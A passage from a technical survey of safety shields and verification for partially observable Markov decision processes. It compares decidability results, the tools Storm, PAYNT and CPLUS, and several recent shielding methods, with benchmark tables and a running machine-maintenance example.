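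The machine is weakly revealing in two versions, the one without inspection and the one with exact inspection. Exact inspection shows the state, a successful service leaves the machine good, and finishing leads to a visible state. If the agent eventually stops taking any of these actions, it runs the machine until it breaks, which it also sees. With noisy inspection, the machine is not weakly revealing, because the agent can inspect forever without being certain of the state. None of the three versions is strongly revealing, since running the machine never reveals whether it is now good or worn. Adding a sensor that reports the true condition after only one action in a hundred would make the machine strongly revealing. The reports must be infallible, because a report that could be wrong would leave more than one state in the support.

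For strongly revealing POMDPs, the almost-sure question is EXPTIME-complete for all parity objectives, including the coBüchi objectives for which it is undecidable in general. Whenever the agent learns the state, its belief assigns that state probability one, so the support determines the belief. Small differences in probability therefore can't accumulate forever, and the algorithm only has to analyse the finite graph of supports. For weakly revealing POMDPs, this method works for a smaller range of parity objectives.

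Asadi and colleagues extend the results for strongly revealing POMDPs to values below one. They show that the limit-sure and almost-sure questions have the same answer for parity objectives, and that an algorithm can approximate the value to within a chosen error in exponential time. Such an approximation settles a threshold question unless the value equals the threshold.

The algorithm first finds all states from which the agent can win almost surely. The value of the parity objective is the highest probability that the agent eventually sees an announcement of one of these states. A finite horizon is enough to approximate this value. If the agent picks randomly among the actions that preserve the highest probability, it has at least a fixed chance, in every block of steps, of learning that it has reached one of the winning states or can no longer reach any. Later steps therefore affect the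 value less and less, and the algorithm can approximate it by backward induction over a finite set of beliefs.

| Class | What an algorithm can compute | Version of the machine that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | exact value | no run action; exact or no inspection |
| Quasi-deterministic | reachability value up to an error | no run action; noisy inspection |
| Posterior-deterministic | reachability value up to an error | run action with a signal for wear |
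| Weakly revealing | almost-sure answers for some parity objectives | original machine; exact or no inspection |
| Strongly revealing | almost-sure answers and approximate values for all parity objectives | sensor that sometimes announces the true condition |

We can already approximate the safety value in every POMDP, so these restrictions mainly give exact answers for the deterministic class and a better time bound for the strongly revealing class.

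### Using tools that may fail to answer

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, which compute probabilities in models such as Markov chains and MDPs. For POMDPs, they explore part of the infinite set of beliefs, or replace it with a finite grid, and compute a lower and an upper bound on the value. Both bounds are correct, so they settle the threshold question if the threshold does not lie between them. But Fijalkow and colleagues point out that the bounds need not converge to the value, so the threshold may stay between them however long the tool runs.

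Another approach is to look for a good controller by any available method and then verify it. Verification is easier than the search because an algorithm can compute the safety probability of a given finite-state controller in polynomial time.

Chakraborty and colleagues use this approach in a tool called CPLUS. It obtains actions from DESPOT, a planner that simulates possible futures and recommends an action for a given history. DESPOT is fast but gives no guarantee for the infinite run. CPLUS combines its recommendations into a controller as follows:

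1. It asks DESPOT for actions after a small set of histories.
2. It builds a finite-state controller that agrees with these answers, using a variant of L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata from queries.
3. It asks Storm for the controller's safety probability. If this is above the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller.
4. Otherwise Storm returns a set of failing runs whose total probability is too high. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller and DESPOT disagree, adds it to its data and builds a new controller. If there is no such point, it reports failure.

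In one example, a robot has to stay inside a small grid with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first controller always moves right and leaves the grid within four steps with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. From this failure, CPLUS learns a controller with four memory states that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. This controller keeps the robot safe with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

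CPLUS is certain to succeed if DESPOT's recommendations amount to a finite-memory policy that beats the threshold by some margin, but nobody can check this condition in advance. DESPOT also maximises a discounted reward, with a discount factor of 0.95 in the experiments, so a failure after 50 steps counts only about 8 percent as much as an immediate one. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the resulting error for each benchmark. The final check prevents CPLUS from returning an unsafe controller, but it can't increase the weight DESPOT gives to late failures.

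The experiments compared CPLUS with Storm and with PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers with more and more memory. CPLUS and PAYNT had 600 seconds per problem, and Storm had 60 seconds to explore beliefs before computing its result. The first test was a safety problem on random grids, five of each size, where a robot has to avoid holes but can't tell safe cells apart. For a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS solved all five 5 × 5 grids, two 10 × 10 grids, one 15 × 15 grid and none of the 20 × 20 grids. PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 grids, each in about a hundredth of a second or less, because a controller with one memory state was usually enough.

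Storm explored millions of beliefs, but its lower bound was zero on every grid. Where it stopped exploring, it had no policy that would keep the robot safe from then on. The approximation algorithm for safety avoids this problem by computing the winning supports first, but even a 5 × 5 grid can have millions of supports if more than 20 of its safe cells look alike.

The other 15 benchmarks in the main comparison are reachability and reach-avoid problems. The table shows a selection. "Size" is the number of memory states in the controller, and a dash means that the tool found no controller in time. The CPLUS results are for the version that uses DESPOT.

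| Benchmark | States | Threshold | CPLUS: size, time | PAYNT: size, time | Storm: lower bound, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 | 0.99 | 25, 78 s | 5, 1.4 s | 1.00, under 1 s |
| Hallway, 50 steps right | 154 | 0.99 | 53, 139 s | – | 1.00, 1 s |
| Five cards, one removed | 306 | 0.5 | 118, 45 s | – | 0.85, 8 s |
| Four cards, one duplicated | 197 | 0.5 | 356, 225 s | – | 0.56, under 1 s |
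| Five cards, one duplicated | 356 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.51, 93 s |
| Refuel | 270 | 0.5 | 3, 5 s | 1, under 1 s | 0.72, 289 s |

CPLUS solved 14 of the 15 and PAYNT solved 10. PAYNT was faster where a small controller existed but found nothing where the agent has to count steps or remember many cards. CPLUS handles larger controllers better but slows down as the number of observations grows. Storm's lower bound was above the threshold on all 15.

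CPLUS therefore answered only threshold questions that Storm or PAYNT had also answered. Its advantage over Storm is that its policies are smaller. On Refuel, Storm explored about 26 million beliefs, while CPLUS returned a controller with three memory states that a small device could run. Taking actions from Storm's policy instead of from DESPOT also helped CPLUS, shrinking its controller for four cards with one duplicated from 356 memory states to 108.

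CPLUS can't handle reachability without a deadline, so Chakraborty and colleagues gave the hallway problems a limit of 100 steps. This is legitimate because any run that reaches the target within 100 steps also counts as reaching it when there is no deadline. If CPLUS fails, however, we still don't know whether a suitable policy exists. To show that none does, we need an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, and that bound must be below the threshold.

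## What the results mean for building a shield

A shield has to judge single actions while the agent is running. For safety with probability one, it only has to look up whether every support that could follow is in the winning region. For a threshold $\lambda$ below one, the ideal is an exact shield, which permits an action precisely when some continuation keeps the probability of staying safe above $\lambda$. If $V(b)$ is the safety value from belief $b$, and unsafe states are absorbing, the exact shield permits action $a$ in belief $b$ when

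$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o}) > \lambda.$$

### No algorithm builds an exact shield for every POMDP

Suppose an algorithm could compute the exact shield's verdicts for every POMDP. Take any POMDP $M$ with initial belief $b$, and add a visible start state and two new actions, Wait and Enter. In the start state, Wait leaves the process where it is, and Enter moves it to a state of $M$ drawn from $b$. Inside $M$, both actions lead straight to an unsafe state, so they are of no use there.

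The shield always permits wait, because an agent that waits forever certainly stays safe. It permits enter exactly when the safety value of $M$ from $b$ is above $\lambda$. An algorithm that computed the shield would therefore answer the threshold question for $M$, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP. The same argument rules out an exact shield for "at least $\lambda$", since that version of the threshold question is also undecidable.

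A single fixed POMDP is enough for this result. We take the POMDP with nine states and seven actions that we built from Rote's fixed automaton, and add a waiting copy of each of the seven automaton states. In a waiting copy, stop leads to the safe absorbing state and every letter leads to the corresponding original state. The new POMDP has 16 states and the same seven actions. At a belief over the waiting copies, the exact shield for $\lambda = 1/7$ always permits stop, and it permits the letters exactly when the corresponding belief in the original POMDP has a safety value above 1/7. No algorithm can decide this for every belief.

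Other POMDPs have exact shields that are easy to compute. For the machine with noisy inspection, let $g$ again be the probability that the machine is good. Inspecting forever is safe from every belief, so we always know the best continuation:

| Action | Highest probability of staying safe | Permitted for $\lambda = 0.99$ if |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | $1$ | always |
| Finish | $g$ | $g > 0.99$ |
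| Service | $1 - g$ | $g < 0.01$ |
| Run | $(1 + g)/2$ | $g > 0.98$ |

Starting from even odds, the shield blocks finish when "good" readings lead by two, because $g$ is then 0.970. It permits finish when they lead by three, which raises $g$ to 0.9945.

### Risk per decision and total risk

The exact shield limits the risk of each decision, given that the agent has survived so far, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes an independent 1 percent risk 100 times, it fails at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

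On the machine, the total can even reach 100 percent. This happens if an agent runs or services the machine as soon as the shield in the table permits it, and inspects otherwise. A run just after a service is harmless, because the machine is then certainly good. For every other run or service, the agent acts as soon as the odds cross the limit. One reading changes the odds by a factor of only $17/3$, so each of these actions breaks the machine with probability at least 0.17 percent. The agent takes infinitely many of them unless it fails first, so it fails with probability one. Every action still passes the test, because the agent could inspect forever afterwards.

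Limiting the total risk is harder, even with full observation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends the agent to a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, so it can't tell these agents apart. To enforce the limit, it has to block the fatal action in at least one room, which also blocks a safe agent that would take the fatal action only there.

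Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that respect the limit but permit only some of the safe policies. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of choices the agent has made. They add a choice to the shield if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still respects the limit. The shield can also grow while the agent is working, but only between episodes, because growing it after every step could let unsafe policies through.

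In one test, a reward-seeking agent steered a delivery drone in a model with 1,859 states, where it failed with probability 0.240 without a shield. The limit was 0.2:

| Shield | Total risk | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Permits only the safest actions | 0 | 21% |
| Blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a fixed amount | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from logs | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built between episodes | 0.160 | 54% |

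The shield in the second row judges each decision separately, and here it blocked nothing.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield more information by making the agent declare how it will divide its risk. Each state carries a risk level, which starts at the limit on total risk. When the agent acts, it assigns a new level to every state that could follow, under two conditions:

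- The average of the new levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current level.
- No new level may be below a computed upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state.

In the example with two rooms, the agent can assign level 1 to the left room and level 0 to the right one, or the reverse. Either safe policy is then available, but the agent must commit to one before it knows which room it will enter.

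If the level is $q$ and an action fails with probability 0.01, the level after surviving is at most $(q - 0.01)/0.99$. An agent that starts at 0.05 can take five such actions. Its level is then about 0.001, which is too low for a sixth. A direct calculation agrees, since the probability of failure is $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$ over five actions and $1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.059$ over six.

The computed risks must be upper bounds, because an underestimate makes a state look safer than it is. Ordinary value iteration, the usual way to compute these risks, approaches the true risk from below, so it gives underestimates if it stops early. Both this method and the shields by Heck and colleagues assume a fully observed MDP whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

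### Shields that allow no risk

When the risk limit is zero, limiting the risk of each decision no longer conflicts with limiting the total, because any number of zero risks adds up to zero. Carr and colleagues tested this kind of shield on learning agents in six grid worlds adapted from the benchmarks by Junges and colleagues. Computing the shields before training took from 2 seconds for a model with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976.

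The agents learned with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. The table counts episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six grid worlds:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Fading out a shield means applying it with a probability that slowly falls to zero. The agent learns to imitate most of the shield's decisions, but its safety is no longer guaranteed. Giving the agent the current support without a shield wasn't enough to prevent violations either.

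The shield also helped agents learn. In the Obstacle grid, an agent that chose randomly crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The benefit was smaller in Evade, where an agent that chose randomly reached the goal in about 1 percent of episodes without a shield and 8 percent with one. In Refuel, the shield reduced rewards when episodes were very short. Unshielded agents often reached the goal within 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while shielded agents went back to recharge and ran out of time.

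As with the deletion procedure, wrong probabilities can't affect this shield's guarantee, but missing transitions can. Suppose the model of our machine omits wear, so that a good machine always stays good. The support then remains {good}, so the shield permits finish after any number of runs. In reality, an agent that runs a good machine twice and then finishes breaks it with probability $0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19$.

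Extra transitions in the model are harmless for safety alone, as Carr and colleagues prove, but they can undermine a reach-avoid guarantee. Suppose that in the model a noisy inspection occasionally gives an infallible reading, but in reality it never does. The support {good, worn} is then winning in the model, so the shield lets the agent run a good machine. Afterwards the shield permits only inspect, and the agent inspects forever without getting an infallible reading. For reach-avoid, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen.

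Shields also work with agents that plan instead of learning. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, add shields to POMCP, a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each action. They compare two ways of applying the shield. Pruning checks only the agent's next action, so the simulated futures can still contain actions that the shield will later forbid. Backtracking also checks the simulated actions, which gives the planner more realistic estimates.

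They also compare two ways of computing the winning region. The central method analyses the whole model at once. The factored method splits a grid into rooms and works backwards from the room with the goal. It handles larger models but can miss a winning support if the only safe route leaves a room and comes back. The table shows average returns over ten runs, with a dash where the computation took more than an hour:

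| Model | States | No shield: return, unsafe visits | Central, pruning | Central, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 979, 1.0 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 742, 40.0 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199, 192.1 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008, 1.9 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

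No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Planning took at most about 1.5 seconds per step, with or without a shield. On the largest model, however, the agent's return fell by almost half even with the best shield.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when POMCP's samples miss a possible state. POMCP represents the belief by a set of sampled states, called particles, and the shield treats this set as the support, so it may permit an action that is unsafe in a missing state. Missing states can make the shield too permissive but never too strict, because removing states from a support can make it winning but can't stop it from being winning. The experiments started with 10,000 particles, and that many independent samples miss a state whose probability is 1 in 100,000 about 90 percent of the time. Tracking the exact support, as Carr and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

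### Shields that block what they cannot certify

If the initial support isn't winning, or if a probability-one shield leaves the agent nothing useful to do, the agent has to accept some risk. Before each action, a shield can then use the converging bounds on the safety value to compute a lower bound within $\varepsilon$ of the probability of staying safe after that action. It permits the action if this lower bound is above $\lambda$.

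This shield never permits an action that the exact shield would block. It permits every action whose safety probability is above $\lambda + \varepsilon$, so it can wrongly block only actions whose probability is between $\lambda$ and $\lambda + \varepsilon$. On the machine with $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it might block finish when "good" readings lead by three, because the lower bound could be as low as 0.9895. A lead of four gives a safety probability of 0.9990, which is high enough for the shield to permit finish. Starting from even odds, reaching a lead of four instead of three takes about 1.5 more inspections on average.

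Running the algorithm for longer reduces $\varepsilon$ and the number of wrongly blocked actions. But no algorithm can always determine whether a blocked action would eventually pass, so a practical shield needs a time limit.

A shield of this kind can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose $\lambda = 0.94$ and an action leads to a belief with safety value 1 with probability 0.9, and to one with safety value 0.5 otherwise. The average is 0.95, so the shield permits the action. But if the agent reaches the second belief, no action has a safety probability above 0.5, so the shield permits none. The exact shield has the same problem, and both shields need a rule for this case, such as taking the action with the highest lower bound.

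The bounds can also limit total risk in a POMDP. As in the method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent carries a risk level, but it assigns the new levels to observations instead of states. For each possible observation, the shield must find a policy whose certified risk from the resulting belief is at most the assigned level. The approximation algorithm for safety produces such policies. If the agent later proposes an action that fails this check, the shield continues with the policy already certified, so the agent always has a permitted action. The total risk stays within the initial level.

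For our machine, the certified policy can be to inspect forever, which has no risk. Suppose the level is 0.01 and the odds of good against worn are 51 to 1. One run breaks the machine with probability $1/104 \approx 0.0096$, so the shield permits it. If the machine survives, the level falls to about 0.0004 and the odds to about 8 to 1. The agent then needs three more "good" readings than "worn" ones before the next run, and four before finishing. The shield that judges each decision separately would require two in both cases. An agent with a total limit of 1 percent can run the machine repeatedly, but only if it becomes more cautious each time.

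Unlike a probability-one shield, these shields depend on accurate probabilities. If a shield is built for inspections that are correct with probability 0.85, but the true probability is 0.75, a lead of three gives odds of only 27 to 1. Finishing then breaks the machine with probability 3.6 percent, rather than the calculated 0.55 percent.

### Shields for a limited number of steps

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this problem for systems with known transitions but unknown observation probabilities, such as an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state, then replace each estimate with a confidence interval. The result is an interval POMDP, in which each observation probability can lie anywhere in its interval.

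Many beliefs are then consistent with the same history. The main shield tracks an envelope, a set that contains all of these beliefs, and updates it by linear programming. It also needs a simpler shield for an agent that sees the true state. The main shield permits an action if, for every belief in the envelope, the simpler shield would permit that action with probability at least $\beta$.

Suppose we know only that our machine's inspection is correct with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Each "looks good" reading multiplies the odds that the machine is good by at least $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and at most $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Starting from even odds, three such readings put the probability that the machine is good between 0.985 and 0.999. The shield blocks finish because the lower end is below $\beta = 0.99$. A fourth such reading raises the lower end to 0.996, so the shield permits finish.

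The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps $H$. If the simpler shield keeps the system in a safe set with probability at least $\gamma$ at each step, the shielded system stays there for $H$ steps with probability at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H,$$

provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence chosen in advance. This is again a limit per decision, and it compounds quickly. For 20 steps with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the guaranteed probability is only 0.36. A guarantee of 0.99 would require $\beta \approx 0.9995$.

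Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four systems, with 200 simulated runs per setting. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs for the two systems where the shields differed most, each at the value of $\beta$ with the fewest failures. TaxiNet is the aircraft system and has 16 states. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only three observations.

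| Shield | TaxiNet: failed, stuck | Obstacle: failed, stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest observation | 8.5, 91.5 | about 1–2, 98–99 |
| Tracks one belief from point estimates | 35.5, 15.5 | 16, 52 |
| Tracks a sample of possible beliefs | 26.5, 26.5 | 8, 86 |
| Tracks the full envelope | 25.5, 21.5 | 6, 80 |
| Support shield by Carr and colleagues | no winning support | about 1–2, 98–99 |

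The envelope led to fewer failures than a single belief, but a quarter of TaxiNet runs still failed, and only 14 percent of Obstacle runs finished safely. The support shield did not help on TaxiNet because it gives a very unlikely state the same weight as a likely one. On CartPole, a balancing task where each observation nearly identifies the state, at least 97 percent of runs finished safely with every shield. Computing the envelope was impractical on the largest system, a version of Refuel with 344 states.

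Some of the stuck runs may come from relying on a shield designed for full observation. Such a shield lets an agent run a good machine on the assumption that the agent will see whether the machine has become worn, which the agent can't do without inspection. After one run, the simpler shield allows finish and run with probability 0.9 each, and service with probability 0.1. All of these are below $\beta = 0.95$, so the agent is stuck, although it could have finished safely one step earlier.

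### What other recent shields assume

Scarbro and Mangal also used TaxiNet to test the conformal shield that Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues published in 2025. This shield replaces the network's single output with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. That guarantee requires the deployment data to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that their order carries no information. A shield can violate this assumption because it changes which states the system visits. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent.

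*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with unknown transition probabilities instead of unreliable sensors. Its method uses samples to learn a set of possible transition probabilities for an MDP, and requires the agent to be safe under the worst of them. The agent is then safe in the real MDP with high confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive with more samples.

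Two other methods don't need to be given a model of the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty. It proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which holds once the learned model is well calibrated. The proof assumes that the dynamics are sufficiently regular, and the shield needs a safe backup policy from the start. *ProSh* (2025) gives each state a risk budget and estimates risk with a learned critic. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, which may be low early in training, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

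| Shield | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Support shield (Carr and colleagues) | no failures | model includes every possible transition |
| Planning shield (Sheng and colleagues) | no failures | same, and particles miss no relevant state |
| Lower bound above $\lambda$ | limited risk per decision | correct POMDP probabilities, enough computing time |
| Risk levels with certified policies | limited total risk | correct POMDP probabilities, enough computing time |
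| Belief envelope (Scarbro and Mangal) | limited risk over $H$ steps, with chosen confidence | known transitions, representative sensor data |
| Risk levels (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | limited total risk | full observation, known safety dynamics |
| Built from logs or between episodes (Heck and colleagues) | limited total risk | full observation, known model |
| Worst-case shield (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | limited total risk, with high confidence | MDP, representative transition samples |
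| Gaussian-process shield (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*) | lower bound on safety probability | regular dynamics, calibrated model, safe backup policy |
| Learned critic (*ProSh*) | safety up to the critic's error | accurate critic, deterministic environment |
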